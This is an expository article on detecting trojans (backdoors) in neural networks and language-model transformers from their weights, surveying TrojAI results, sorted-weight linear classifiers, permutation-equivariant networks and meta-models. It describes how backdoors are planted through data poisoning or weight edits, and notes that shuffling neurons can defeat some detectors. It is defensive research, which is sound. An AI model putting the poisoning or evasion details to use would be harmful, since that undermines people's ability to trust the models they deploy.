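# Permutation-equivariant weight-space networks as trojan detectors for transformers

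## Trojans, meta-classifiers and the order of neurons

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the trojan. One way to look for trojans is to train a second neural network that takes the first model's parameters as input. This is called a weight-space network, because a model's weight space is the set of all its possible parameter settings. A model's internal units can be arranged in many different orders without changing the function it computes, but each order gives a different list of parameters. Networks for images or text don't face this difficulty. Permutation-equivariant weight-space networks are designed so that the order doesn't affect the classification. Researchers developed them mostly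 on small, simple networks, and few studies have tested them directly on trojaned transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

### Trojans and the people who look for them

The usual example is a traffic-sign classifier. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) recounts an earlier demonstration in which the classifier recognised signs correctly but reported a speed limit when someone put a sticky note on a stop sign. Attackers commonly plant such a trojan by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to some of the examples, change the labels of those examples to the one they want, and train as usual. Attackers with access to the finished model can also edit its weights directly. In a language model, the trigger may be a word or short phrase, and the behaviour can be more elaborate. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese,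 Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes models that answered a question correctly and then went on to advertise a fictional product.

Their document is the final report of TrojAI, the main public effort on the problem. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced the programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. At first it aimed only to detect trojans. A second phase, from 2022, covered more kinds of model and added mitigation, which means removing a trojan while keeping the model useful. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the contestants' detectors on models they could not inspect. In total, the testers trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, ranging from networks of a few small layers to language models of up to 9 billion parameters.

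TrojAI concentrated on model-level detection, in which an inspector gives one verdict on a finished model. The inspector has the model, including its weights, but neither the training data nor the trigger, just like anyone who downloads a model from a public repository or buys one from a vendor. Other defences screen a training set for poisoned examples, or screen inputs one at a time while the model runs.

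Trojans are hard to detect partly because they resemble ordinary defects. A badly trained network may also misclassify one category consistently, and Reese and colleagues call such false positives a major issue throughout the programme. The testers responded by training their models to high accuracy and hardening them against adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to provoke an error. This precaution matters for any detector that learns from examples. If the trojaned models in its training set also performed slightly worse than the clean ones, the detector could score well by learning to spot poor training instead of trojans.

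### How a meta-classifier learns, and how to score it

A meta-classifier takes a whole trained model as input and classifies it, here as clean or trojaned. The defender trains it on a reference population, a set of models with known labels. The defender computes a list of features F(f) for each model f in the population, then fits an ordinary classifier to the pairs (F(f), b), where b is 1 if f has a trojan and 0 if not. To test a suspect model, the defender computes the same features, and the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1.

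Each training example for a meta-classifier is an entire trained network, so large datasets are hard to produce. TrojAI's March 2021 round on sentiment classifiers had 1,656 training models, while its April 2024 round on language models had 12 for training and 12 for testing.

Cross-entropy, one of the two main scoring measures, penalises a predicted probability p by −ln p if the model has a trojan and by −ln(1 − p) if it is clean, averaged over all models. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores ln 2, about 0.693. To complete TrojAI's first round, a detector had to score below half of that, 0.3465 (TrojAI, 2020, *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*). The team IceTorch scored 0.225. For a clean model, the penalty is 2.3 for an answer of 0.9, 4.6 for 0.99 and infinite for 1. Contestants soon learned to limit the penalty for confident mistakes by clipping their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and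 they worked a good deal on calibration that had little to do with finding trojans.

The programme eventually moved to AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives two trojaned models 0.9 and 0.6, and two clean models 0.7 and 0.2. The trojaned model scores higher in three of the four possible trojaned-clean pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

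AUC and cross-entropy can disagree. On TrojAI's third malware-detection round, a detector based on weight statistics had an AUC of 0.72, clearly better than chance, but a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than answering 0.5 every time. AUC is easier to do well on, and it doesn't set the threshold that someone needs to judge a single suspect model. It is also coarse on small test sets. If 6 of 12 models have trojans, there are only 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, so reversing the order of one pair changes the AUC by almost 0.03. NIST also warned on its leaderboard that the scores describe performance on the dataset in question and do not measure a detector's general quality.

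### Querying a model or reading its weights

Some meta-classifiers use a model's outputs instead of its weights. Meta Neural Trojan Detection, by Xu and colleagues, feeds ten inputs to a model and passes the concatenated outputs to a small two-layer network. The inputs and the network are trained together. For each task, the defender trains 2,048 trojaned and 2,048 clean reference models on a small dataset of their own. The average AUC across image, speech, electricity-use and text classifiers was over 0.97, and the lowest was 0.89, on movie reviews. *Universal Litmus Patterns*, by Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, similarly optimised a handful of probe images, using about 2,000 convolutional image classifiers per dataset. It reported AUCs near 1 on two simple datasets, 0.96 on traffic signs and 0.94 on the harder Tiny-ImageNet, all on test models whose triggers did not appear in the training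 models. Reordering neurons doesn't change a model's outputs, so it doesn't affect these detectors, but they need inputs that expose a trojan without containing its trigger.

Detectors that read the weights need no inputs, and by 2026 some worked on language models. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) examined LoRA adapters, which are compact weight updates that users add to a pretrained model. They reduced each adapter to 20 numbers and trained a logistic regression on them, which classified every unseen test adapter correctly for three base models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses no reference population of other models. Its fixed statistic, computed from a fine-tuned model's weights, ranks one of the trigger's own tokens first in the vocabulary. According to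 *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), no known reference population for training detectors includes clean models with a harmless rule as narrow as a trojan. A detector trained without such models might flag any narrow conditional behaviour, malicious or not.

### Swapping two neurons

Reading weights directly raises the question of the order of neurons again, which a very small network can illustrate. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and one output. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The right-hand column shows the same network with its hidden neurons swapped.

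| | Original | Neurons swapped |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) | ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) |
| h₂ | ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) |
| Output | 4h₁ − 2h₂ | −2h₁ + 4h₂ |
| Output for input (1, 1) | 12 − 4 = 8 | −4 + 12 = 8 |
| Weights as one vector | (1, 2, 3, −1, 4, −2) | (3, −1, 1, 2, −2, 4) |

The two columns agree on every input, since they add the same two terms in a different order, but their vectors differ in all six places. The Euclidean distance between the vectors is about 9.9, while the original is only 5.9 from the vector of six zeros, which belongs to a network that outputs 0 for every input. A flattened-weight classifier, which reads all parameters as one long vector in storage order, can easily go wrong here. For example, if it labeled a model trojaned whenever the first number exceeded 2, it would label the right-hand network trojaned but not the left-hand one.

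In matrix form the network is W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the ReLU. For any permutation matrix P, replacing W₁ with PᵀW₁ and W₂ with W₂P leaves the function unchanged. Because σ acts on each neuron separately, W₂Pσ(PᵀW₁x) = W₂PPᵀσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x). Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, trace the general observation of this symmetry to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) stress in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* that the same permutation must be applied to both matrices. Swapping only the first-layer weights in the example changes the function, and the input (1, 1) then gives 4 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 2.

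Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) define invariant and equivariant maps in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*. Here v denotes the weights and gv the same weights after a permitted reordering g. A map Ψ is invariant if Ψ(gv) = Ψ(v), so reordering the input doesn't change the output. It is equivariant if Ψ(gv) = gΨ(v), so reordering the input reorders the output in the same way.

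In the example, one map assigns each hidden neuron the sum of its incoming weights, multiplied by its outgoing weight. This gives (12, −4) for the original network and (−4, 12) for the swapped one, so the map is equivariant. The sum of the two numbers is invariant, since it is 8 for both networks.

A trojan verdict should be invariant to the order of neurons. Summing each layer's weights at the start achieves this, but it discards the information about which incoming weights belong with which outgoing weight. The original network's first-layer weights sum to 5 and its second-layer weights to 2, and the faulty network, with only its first layer swapped, has the same two sums. The equivariant step keeps that information. For the faulty network it gives (8, −6), which totals 2, while the original's total is 8.

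This is why the standard layout has several equivariant layers first, then one invariant layer that sums or averages over neurons, then an ordinary classifier. As Zhou and colleagues note, a chain of equivariant maps is itself equivariant, and adding an invariant map at the end makes the whole chain invariant. The invariance holds for any values of the detector's parameters, so training cannot break it.

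Dayan and colleagues proved that restricting the layers does not rule out useful detectors for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of plain layers like the one above. The prominent permutation-equivariant designs can approximate, as closely as one likes, any continuous quantity that depends only on the function such a network computes. The theorem does not establish whether training would find such a detector from a few hundred examples.

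### Inside a transformer block

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each, called the residual stream. The model is a stack of blocks, and each block adds to the stream in two steps, attention and a feed-forward part.

Attention moves information between tokens, and it does so through several heads working in parallel. Each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices turn the tokens' vectors into queries and keys, and the match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much the first draws on the second. The value matrix determines what information passes along, and the output matrix converts the result back into a form that the head can add to the stream. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes this for a matrix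 X of token vectors as

Attention(X) = Σᵢ softmax(XQᵢ(XKᵢ)ᵀ / √d) XVᵢOᵢ

where i runs over the heads, d is the width of a head, and the softmax turns the matches into proportions that add up to 1. The heads enter only through a sum. Moving a head to another position, with all four of its matrices, therefore changes the order of the terms and nothing else.

The feed-forward part treats each token separately. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes it as W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ is a simple nonlinear function. Apart from the added constants b₁ and b₂, it has the same form as the two-neuron example, and its hidden neurons can be swapped in the same way.

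Twelve heads in a single layer can be ordered in 12 × 11 × … × 1 = 479,001,600 ways. BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018, has twelve such layers, and each can be shuffled independently, so its heads alone allow about 10¹⁰⁴ arrangements. For the 3,072 hidden neurons in just one of its feed-forward parts, the number of possible orders has more than 9,000 digits.

Not every reordering preserves the network's function, however, because the coordinates of an attention head must stay together. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the example of a layer with two heads of width four, whose eight internal coordinates have 40,320 possible orders. Of these, 39,168 mix coordinates between the heads and do not in general preserve the function, leaving 1,152 that do. A detector that ignored head membership would treat many different functions as the same one. Reordering the residual stream's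 coordinates requires matching changes in every block, since every block reads from it and writes to it. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows that attention heads also have continuous symmetries, in which an invertible matrix alters the query matrix and a compensating change to the key matrix cancels the effect.

### Four responses to the symmetry

A designer can ignore neuron order and classify the flattened weights. Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, call flattening a common approach and say that neglecting the symmetries greatly degrades performance. In trojan detection, the size of the problem depends largely on how the models were trained. Networks trained from scratch start from different random numbers, so neuron 7 in one has no particular relation to neuron 7 in another. Fine-tuned copies of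 one pretrained model mostly keep its neuron order, and Reese and colleagues report that the weights of such copies drift little, which made weight analysis easier. All of TrojAI's language-model rounds used fine-tuned models, so accidental differences in neuron order were probably a mild problem for the largest transformers in the programme. An attacker can still deliberately shuffle a model's neurons before releasing it, without changing how the model works.

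The designer can also remove the ambiguity in neuron order beforehand, by sorting the weights or by aligning each model's neurons with those of a reference model. Alignment looks most promising for a shuffled fine-tune of a known public model, since most of its neurons should still have a close match in the original.

A third response is to train the classifier on permuted copies of the reference population so that it learns to ignore order. But by the counts above, a million copies would include only about 0.2% of the head orders in one twelve-head layer.

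The last approach is to build the symmetry into the detector. Simple statistics already do this to a limited extent, because reordering a weight matrix doesn't change its mean, its largest entry or its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Equivariant layers go further by letting training decide which order-independent features to compute. Navon and colleagues found that their equivariant network did significantly better than baselines that used permuted copies and alignment. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that equivariant networks consistently beat non-equivariant ones. Those experiments examined multilayer perceptrons and small convolutional networks, and the tasks included predicting a classifier's accuracy and recognising images stored as network weights, but not trojan detection.

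## Linear classifiers on flattened and sorted weights

In trojan detection, an equivariant network has to beat a logistic regression baseline. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treated every parameter of a model as a separate feature and found that a linear boundary could separate trojaned models from clean ones on most of the datasets tested, some of which contained transformers. Neuron order mattered a great deal for some models trained from scratch, and much less for fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model.

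Clemens (2021) had already tried flattened weights on a small scale in *MLDS*, a dataset of recurrent networks with 4,364 parameters that imitate five simple machines. Half of the networks also invert their next three outputs after a particular sequence of three commands, which amounts to a trojan. For each machine, Clemens trained off-the-shelf classifiers on 800 networks with the trojan and 800 without it. A naive Bayes classifier correctly classified 99% or 100% of the validation networks for three of the machines, but only 61% and 55% for the other two.

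Huster and colleagues first tried a simpler feature, the size of the weights, because a trojaned model has to react strongly to a small trigger and might be expected to have larger weights. They measured size in the ResNet image classifiers from TrojAI's Round 11 using the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in a tensor (one array of parameters). The average norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than chance. However, a random forest that received each tensor's norm separately classified 64% of held-out models correctly. The norms therefore contained some information about trojans, even though trojaned models did not have reliably larger weights overall.

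### From all the weights to 1,000

The detector needs a reference population of models with the same architecture, and Huster and colleagues fit a separate classifier for each architecture. If a few tensors differ in size between models, as those in the last layer do when the number of classes varies, they leave those tensors out.

They first select tensors by fitting a logistic regression to each one alone, averaging its AUC on held-out models over several splits, and keeping the 25 tensors with the highest averages. This protects small tensors. A model might have a normalisation layer with 64 values and a token-embedding matrix with 20 million, and if weights were selected individually, most of them could come from the matrix by chance.

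Suppose the population has 12 clean models and 11 trojaned ones. A weight unrelated to the trojan has a 2 in 1,352,078 probability of separating the two groups perfectly, so about 30 of 20 million such weights would do so by chance. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number is far below one.

Huster and colleagues next apply reference-model subtraction. In most TrojAI rounds, every model of a given architecture began as a copy of the same public pretrained model, so subtracting that model's weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed. They then divide each tensor by its standard deviation.

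For example, suppose fine-tuning changes a pretrained tensor from (2, −1, 0.5) to (2.02, −1, 0.48). The difference is (0.02, 0, −0.02), which normalisation turns into roughly (1.22, 0, −1.22). A model that moved twice as far in the same direction, to (2.04, −1, 0.46), gives the same result. Without the subtraction, the standard deviation would mostly reflect the pretrained weights, which all the models share. Huster and colleagues point out that subtraction alone only shifts the origin, so it cannot make inseparable groups separable. They found normalisation particularly effective when combined with subtraction.

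They then reduce the remaining weights to 1,000. For each weight k they compute AUCₖ, the AUC of a detector that uses that weight alone, and rank the weights by

σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|

A weight that is larger in the trojaned model in nine out of ten trojaned-clean pairs has an AUC of 0.9, and one that is smaller in nine out of ten has an AUC of 0.1. The two are equally useful to a linear classifier, and both have σₖ = 0.4. The criterion misses a weight that trojans increase in some models and decrease in others, but a linear classifier would miss it too.

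The last step is logistic regression. If t is the list of 1,000 selected values, the probability of a trojan is 1/(1 + e^−(w·t + b)), where the coefficients w and the constant b are learned in training. For the TrojAI rounds, they tune only the strength of regularisation, which keeps the coefficients small. They try values from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴ on 30 random splits, each with 10% of the models held out, and keep the value with the lowest cross-entropy.

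### Random starts and shared ancestors

This pipeline does not account for neuron order. To remove its influence, Huster and colleagues added an optional step, tensor sorting, which flattens a tensor into a list and sorts the entries from smallest to largest. Any reordering of the neurons then gives the same list.

Huster and colleagues compared sorted and unsorted versions on two groups of image classifiers. One group came from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition about trojans designed to evade detection. The competition provided 250 labelled models for each of four tasks, all trained from random initial weights. They repeatedly held out 10% of these models and averaged the AUCs.

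The other group was NIST's *image-classification-sep2022*, the dataset for TrojAI's Round 11. Its 288 training models started from public pretrained networks and classify invented traffic signs on photographs of roads. Their triggers are coloured polygons or photo filters, some of which work only in the right place, colour or texture. This round's vision transformer, ViT-B/32, has about 88 million parameters. The paper gives no parameter count for the vision transformer in the first group.

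| Starting weights | Architecture | Task | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Five-layer convolutional network | MNIST digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 objects | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Random | ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 objects | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random | Vision transformer | GTSRB traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Pretrained | MobileNetV2 | Invented traffic signs | 0.96 | 0.94 |
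| Pretrained | ResNet50 | Invented traffic signs | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained | ViT-B/32 | Invented traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Without sorting, the same linear method was useless on one vision transformer and almost perfect on another, even though the attention heads and feed-forward neurons in both could come in any order. The most likely reason for the difference is that the models in the second group were derived from the same original model.

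When training starts from scratch, the initial weights of a hidden layer are usually independent draws from one distribution. Training also treats all the neurons alike, so over many runs every position has the same average weights. A trojan may depend on a few neurons, but their positions vary from model to model.

Let Wᵢⱼ be the weight from input j to hidden neuron i, and let mⱼ be its average over training runs, which is the same for every i. A linear classifier's score Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼWᵢⱼ then has the average Σⱼ mⱼ(Σᵢ cᵢⱼ). A trojan can therefore shift the average score only by changing some mⱼ, not by changing particular neurons in ways that average out across runs.

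Fine-tuning starts from one specific set of weights, in which each neuron already has a role, and gradient descent changes those weights in small steps. Exchanging two neurons would require large changes to both sets of weights and would not lower the loss, since the swapped network computes the same function. Fine-tuned copies therefore keep the order of their neurons and attention heads. Reese and colleagues describe such copies as lying in the same basin of the loss landscape, the region of weight space around one good solution, whereas models trained from scratch end up in different basins.

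Sorting helps in the random case because it converts differences in the distribution of weights into differences at fixed positions. Suppose a tensor contains −1, 0 and 1 in clean models and −2, 0 and 2 in trojaned ones, always in random order. Every position averages 0 in both groups, so a linear classifier cannot reliably separate the two groups. After sorting, the last entry is always 1 in a clean model and 2 in a trojaned one.

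However, the unsorted detector sometimes works on models trained from random weights. It scored 1.0 on the CIFAR-100 models, and 1.00 and 0.89 on TrojAI's Rounds 14 and 16, whose reinforcement-learning models also began with random weights. One possible reason is that inputs and outputs have fixed places even when hidden neurons don't. A colour channel, an image class or an available action has the same index in every model. If a trojan changes the average weight attached to one of them (mⱼ in the formula), a linear classifier can detect the change without sorting. Huster and colleagues did not test this explanation.

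### How much sorting costs on fine-tuned models

The table suggests that sorting makes trojans in fine-tuned models much harder to detect, but the Round 11 leaderboard results conflict with this. NIST tested detectors there on 216 models hidden from contestants, and the sorted detector had an AUC of 0.99, the same as the unsorted one. This is hard to reconcile with the table's AUCs of 0.94, 0.80 and 0.81 for the three architectures. If the architectures were equally common, a third of all pairs of one trojaned and one clean model would share an architecture. Even if the detector ranked every other pair correctly, its overall AUC could be no higher than 0.95. The two sets of results must come from different test models or different fits, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

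The leaderboard results allow a cleaner comparison because several versions of the detector differ in only one or two steps. Rounds 10 and 11 contain object detectors and image classifiers, and Round 15 contains question-answering transformers. All versions below include tensor selection.

| Sorting | Reference model subtracted | Normalisation | Round 10 | Round 11 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
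| No | Yes | Each tensor | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| No | No | Each tensor | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Yes | Yes | Each tensor | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Yes | No | Each tensor | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Yes | Yes | Whole model | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Sorting did no harm in any of these rounds without reference-model subtraction. The one large loss was in Round 15, where AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.81, and it occurred only when sorting was combined with subtraction and separate normalisation of each tensor. Normalising the whole model by a single scale instead brought the AUC back to 0.95.

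This makes sense because sorting discards where in a tensor the changes occurred, and normalising each tensor discards how far it moved compared with the others. A detector that does both to the fine-tuning changes can use only the shape of their distribution. However, this result comes from one round, and it is unclear whether the pattern would recur elsewhere.

The unsorted detector's scores of 0.97 and 0.98 on transformers show that a classifier on flattened weights can find trojans in attention models derived from the same pretrained network. The classifier needs no special handling of attention heads, because models with a shared starting point already have their heads in the same order.

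Later detectors for language models also look at differences from a pretrained model. A LoRA adapter is already such a difference, since it consists of pairs of small matrices, and the product of each pair is added to an existing weight matrix. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) computed norms for the 196 updates in each adapter for the language model Qwen 2.5 1.5B. These norms perfectly separated the trojaned adapters in its test group from the clean ones. Norms had been nearly useless on the complete weights of the Round 11 ResNets, though the models and attacks were also different.

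In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, a language model reads a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed the weights. It flagged 40 of 47 trojaned updates and none of 80 clean ones, but in a separate test it missed all 48 trojaned LoRA adapters. The same language model flagged 41 of those 48 when it compared outputs instead, so the trojans were present. The adapters had changed only attention weights, while an important table in the summary covered only feed-forward weights. Even with a known ancestor, then, a detector may miss a trojan if its features leave out the attention matrices.

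### What sorting destroys

Sorting keeps every value in a tensor but loses the relations between them. These two matrices contain the same four numbers, and both sort to (0, 0, 1, 1):

| | Matrix A | Matrix B |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Second row | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Output for input (x₁, x₂) | (x₁, x₂) | (x₁ + x₂, 0) |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |

Matrix A passes on both inputs, while matrix B passes on only their sum, so A has rank 2 and B has rank 1. Rank is the number of independent combinations of inputs that a matrix passes on, and reordering rows and columns doesn't change it. A detector could tell these matrices apart by their singular values but not by their sorted entries. This could matter for detecting trojans, because an attacker may add one as a low-rank change, which affects many weights in a coordinated way.

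Sorting ignores far more reorderings than the symmetry requires. The nine entries of a 3 × 3 matrix have 362,880 possible orders, but only 36 of them come from rearranging whole rows and columns. The gap grows rapidly as the matrix gets larger.

Sorting each tensor separately also loses the connections between layers. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, swapping only the first-layer weights changed the output for (1, 1) from 8 to 2. In both the original and the faulty network, the sorted weights are (−1, 1, 2, 3) for the first layer and (−2, 4) for the second, so the detector must give both networks the same score.

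In attention layers, sorting can also give different features to networks that compute the same function. For example, doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves the function unchanged but changes the sorted lists of both query and key weights.

Model alignment would in principle preserve more than sorting. It reorders a model's neurons to match a reference model as closely as possible, keeping each neuron's weights together. One way is to choose the order that gives the largest total dot product between matched rows of weights. If the reference rows are (1, 2) and (3, −1) and the suspect model's rows are (3.1, −1) and (1, 2.2), the total is 1.9 in the stored order and 15.7 after a swap, so alignment swaps the suspect model's rows. In a deep network, each layer's order affects the next layer's weights, so the matching has to be consistent across layers.

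Huster and colleagues tried aligning models before detection, sorting along particular dimensions, and using singular vectors, the directions along which a matrix stretches its input. None of these methods reliably beat plain sorting, though the paper gives no scores for them. For models trained from scratch, this may be because many neurons have no true counterpart in the reference model, so even the best match is poor. SRI International, another TrojAI team, instead built row and column symmetry into its networks.

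Huster and colleagues did not test the more promising case for alignment, a fine-tuned model whose neurons an attacker has deliberately shuffled. Their best detector would have difficulty with such a model. Subtracting the original two-neuron network from its swapped copy leaves a difference of length 9.9, although the two networks compute the same function. Sorting that difference doesn't help. The detector would have to sort both models or restore the original order before subtracting.

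### Text transformers and spare capacity

The 0.97 AUC on Round 15 came from training on 120 models, about 40 for each of three architectures. The best competing AUC on the leaderboard was 0.99. Reese and colleagues report 0.95 for another simple detector, which feeds summary statistics such as means, norms and singular values to a standard classifier. Most of those statistics don't depend on neuron order, so a high AUC on this round was possible without exploiting alignment.

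Round 9 was harder. According to NIST's *nlp-summary-jan2022*, it covered sentiment classification, question answering and named-entity recognition (labelling the people, places and organisations in a text). The transformers for each task were RoBERTa-base (about 125 million parameters), DistilBERT (about 65 million) and ELECTRA-small (about 14 million). The triggers were words such as "standard" or phrases such as "Sobriety checkpoint in Germany".

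The 210 training models were divided among nine separate classifiers, or about 23 models each. Many of the classifiers performed poorly, as expected from the chance calculation above. Huster and colleagues then added the published test models to the training set and evaluated on a further holdout set. NIST lists 420 test models, which would bring the average to 70 per classifier. Every classifier now reached an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77, which is better than guessing but far below the result on Round 15.

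Question answering was the hardest task, and the detector did better on it with ELECTRA and DistilBERT than with RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues take this as support for the spare-capacity conjecture, which holds that a model with more parameters than its task requires can store a trojan in weights it barely uses, while a trojan in a model without spare capacity has to alter weights the task depends on. NIST's training records fit this explanation. On clean questions, RoBERTa's F1 score (a measure of answer accuracy, with a maximum of 1) was well above 0.8. ELECTRA levelled off at around 0.75 and DistilBERT below 0.7, so these two smaller models probably had no capacity to spare.

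There are other possible explanations. RoBERTa also gives the classifier many more weights to choose from, which increases the risk of overfitting when training models are scarce. Reese and colleagues raise this problem when discussing their own finding that larger models are harder to check, and add that different architectures are not strictly comparable. The question-answering models also had ten kinds of trigger configuration, against four for sentiment and three for named entities, so each classifier had only a few training examples of each kind. If the conjecture is right, one defence would be to train models no larger than their task requires, so that any trojan leaves clearer marks in the weights. Huster and colleagues propose this defence but did not try it.

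On the Trojan Detection Challenge models, the method generally needed about 50 training models per architecture, although a few architectures required far fewer. This is a modest number for small image classifiers, but Reese and colleagues report that some later TrojAI rounds supplied only one clean and one trojaned model for training.

### Unfamiliar triggers

A detector trained on known trojans is of limited use if it recognises only the triggers it was trained on. Huster and colleagues tested for this limitation on 400 models that they trained from random weights on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Some models had a checkerboard trigger, others a faint watermark, and the rest were clean. With or without a trojan, the fully connected networks averaged 90% accuracy on normal images and the convolutional ones 93%, so the detector could not succeed just by spotting badly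 trained models.

When training and test models had the same mix of triggers, the sorted detector needed only 20 training models to exceed an AUC of 0.95. Huster and colleagues then trained it on clean models and models with one trigger, and tested it on other clean models and models with the other trigger.

| Architecture | Trigger in training | Trigger in test | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
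| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

Both kinds of trojan evidently leave a common trace in the sorted weights. But the models were small, and both triggers were fixed patterns added to the same kind of image, so switching from one kind to the other was a fairly mild change.

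The trojan detector failed on TrojAI's Round 13, a much harder test. The unsorted version had an AUC of 0.52, and the other six versions scored between 0.51 and 0.56. The models in this round were object detectors, which draw boxes around things in an image and label them. According to NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, the round used three architectures, including a transformer called DETR, and both road scenes and aerial photographs. Some triggers changed a box's label, while others deleted a box, moved it or added a new one.

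Huster and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the training and test models, including their triggers. The same method had scored 0.96 on the object detectors of Round 10, so object detection alone can't explain the failure. NIST designed Round 13 partly to examine the effect of spare capacity by comparison with Round 10, but it also changed the image domains, so the causes are hard to separate.

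The weights were still informative in Round 13. The summary-statistics detector that Reese and colleagues describe had an AUC of 0.75, well above the linear classifier's, but it had to extract many features and took far longer to run than in other rounds. The best entry, with an AUC of 0.93, used trigger inversion, which requires running the model to search for an input pattern that activates the trojan.

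## A meta-model that learns from weights without built-in symmetry

Sorting removes the effect of neuron order but also discards information about which weights belong together. A neural network can instead read the weights in their stored order and learn from examples which differences between models matter. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco et al., 2023), a poster at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop, uses this approach. "Meta-model" is the paper's term for a weight-space network.

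Langosco and colleagues used a reference population of about 4,000 clean and trojaned convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Their meta-model detected trojans with more than 99% accuracy when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers. For trojans outside that distribution, they claim only "some success".

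This early result showed that a trained network could find trojans in small image classifiers from their weights alone, but not that the task needed such a flexible detector. A year later, the sorted linear classifier of Huster and colleagues reached an AUC of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 networks with only 250 labelled models, although the triggers and architectures differed, so the two scores can't be used to rank the methods. Even at 99% accuracy, half of a detector's alarms would be false if one in 100 downloaded models had a trojan and the detector erred equally often on clean and trojaned models.

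Unfamiliar attacks remain a problem. *Weight Oracles* (2026), a paper on training language models to read raw weights, reports that detectors based on weight statistics failed when the kind of attack changed. It also cites another 2026 finding that success on known attacks did not carry over to unseen ones.

### Cutting the weights into tokens

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input, so a transformer meta-model needs a way to turn a network's weights into tokens. *Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability* (Dordevic, 2023), a Cambridge thesis supervised by Langosco and David Krueger, describes one. Dordevic flattens each layer separately, cuts it into chunks of a fixed size and pads short chunks with zeros. The same linear layer turns each chunk into a token. The meta-model then adds a learned position code to each token, passes the sequence through a standard transformer,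 and combines the outputs into a prediction. With 64 weights per chunk, a network of 2,043 parameters becomes 38 tokens.

The two-neuron network from the first section, cut into chunks of two weights, shows what happens to neuron order.

| Token | Original | Neurons swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first chunk | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Layer 1, second chunk | (3, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Layer 2, only chunk | (4, −2) | (−2, 4) |

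Attention by itself does not depend on the order of tokens, so without position codes the exchange in layer 1 would have no effect. The layer 2 token would still change, because the swap happened inside the chunk. Removing the position codes would also prevent the meta-model from identifying which layer a chunk came from.

Such a meta-model can still be much better than a linear classifier on the same weights. Dordevic trained one on small convolutional networks for recognising handwritten digits, all initialised with the same random seed. It identified the optimiser used in training 99.7% of the time, against 77% for a linear model. It was barely better at identifying the activation function, at 90% against 89%. On another collection of networks, with varied seeds and far fewer training examples, the meta-model's accuracy on activation functions fell to 83%.

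In another of Dordevic's experiments, each of about 7,500 small networks learned nine of the ten digits, and the meta-model had to identify the missing one. It was right 94% of the time when the remaining digits always had the same order in the output layer. When Dordevic shuffled the outputs, accuracy fell to 38%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing. Dordevic concludes that the meta-model had probably relied on a predictable pattern in the last layer. A trojan detector could exploit fixed output positions in the same way, for example if most trojans in its reference population redirected inputs to the same few classes.

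### Training on permuted copies

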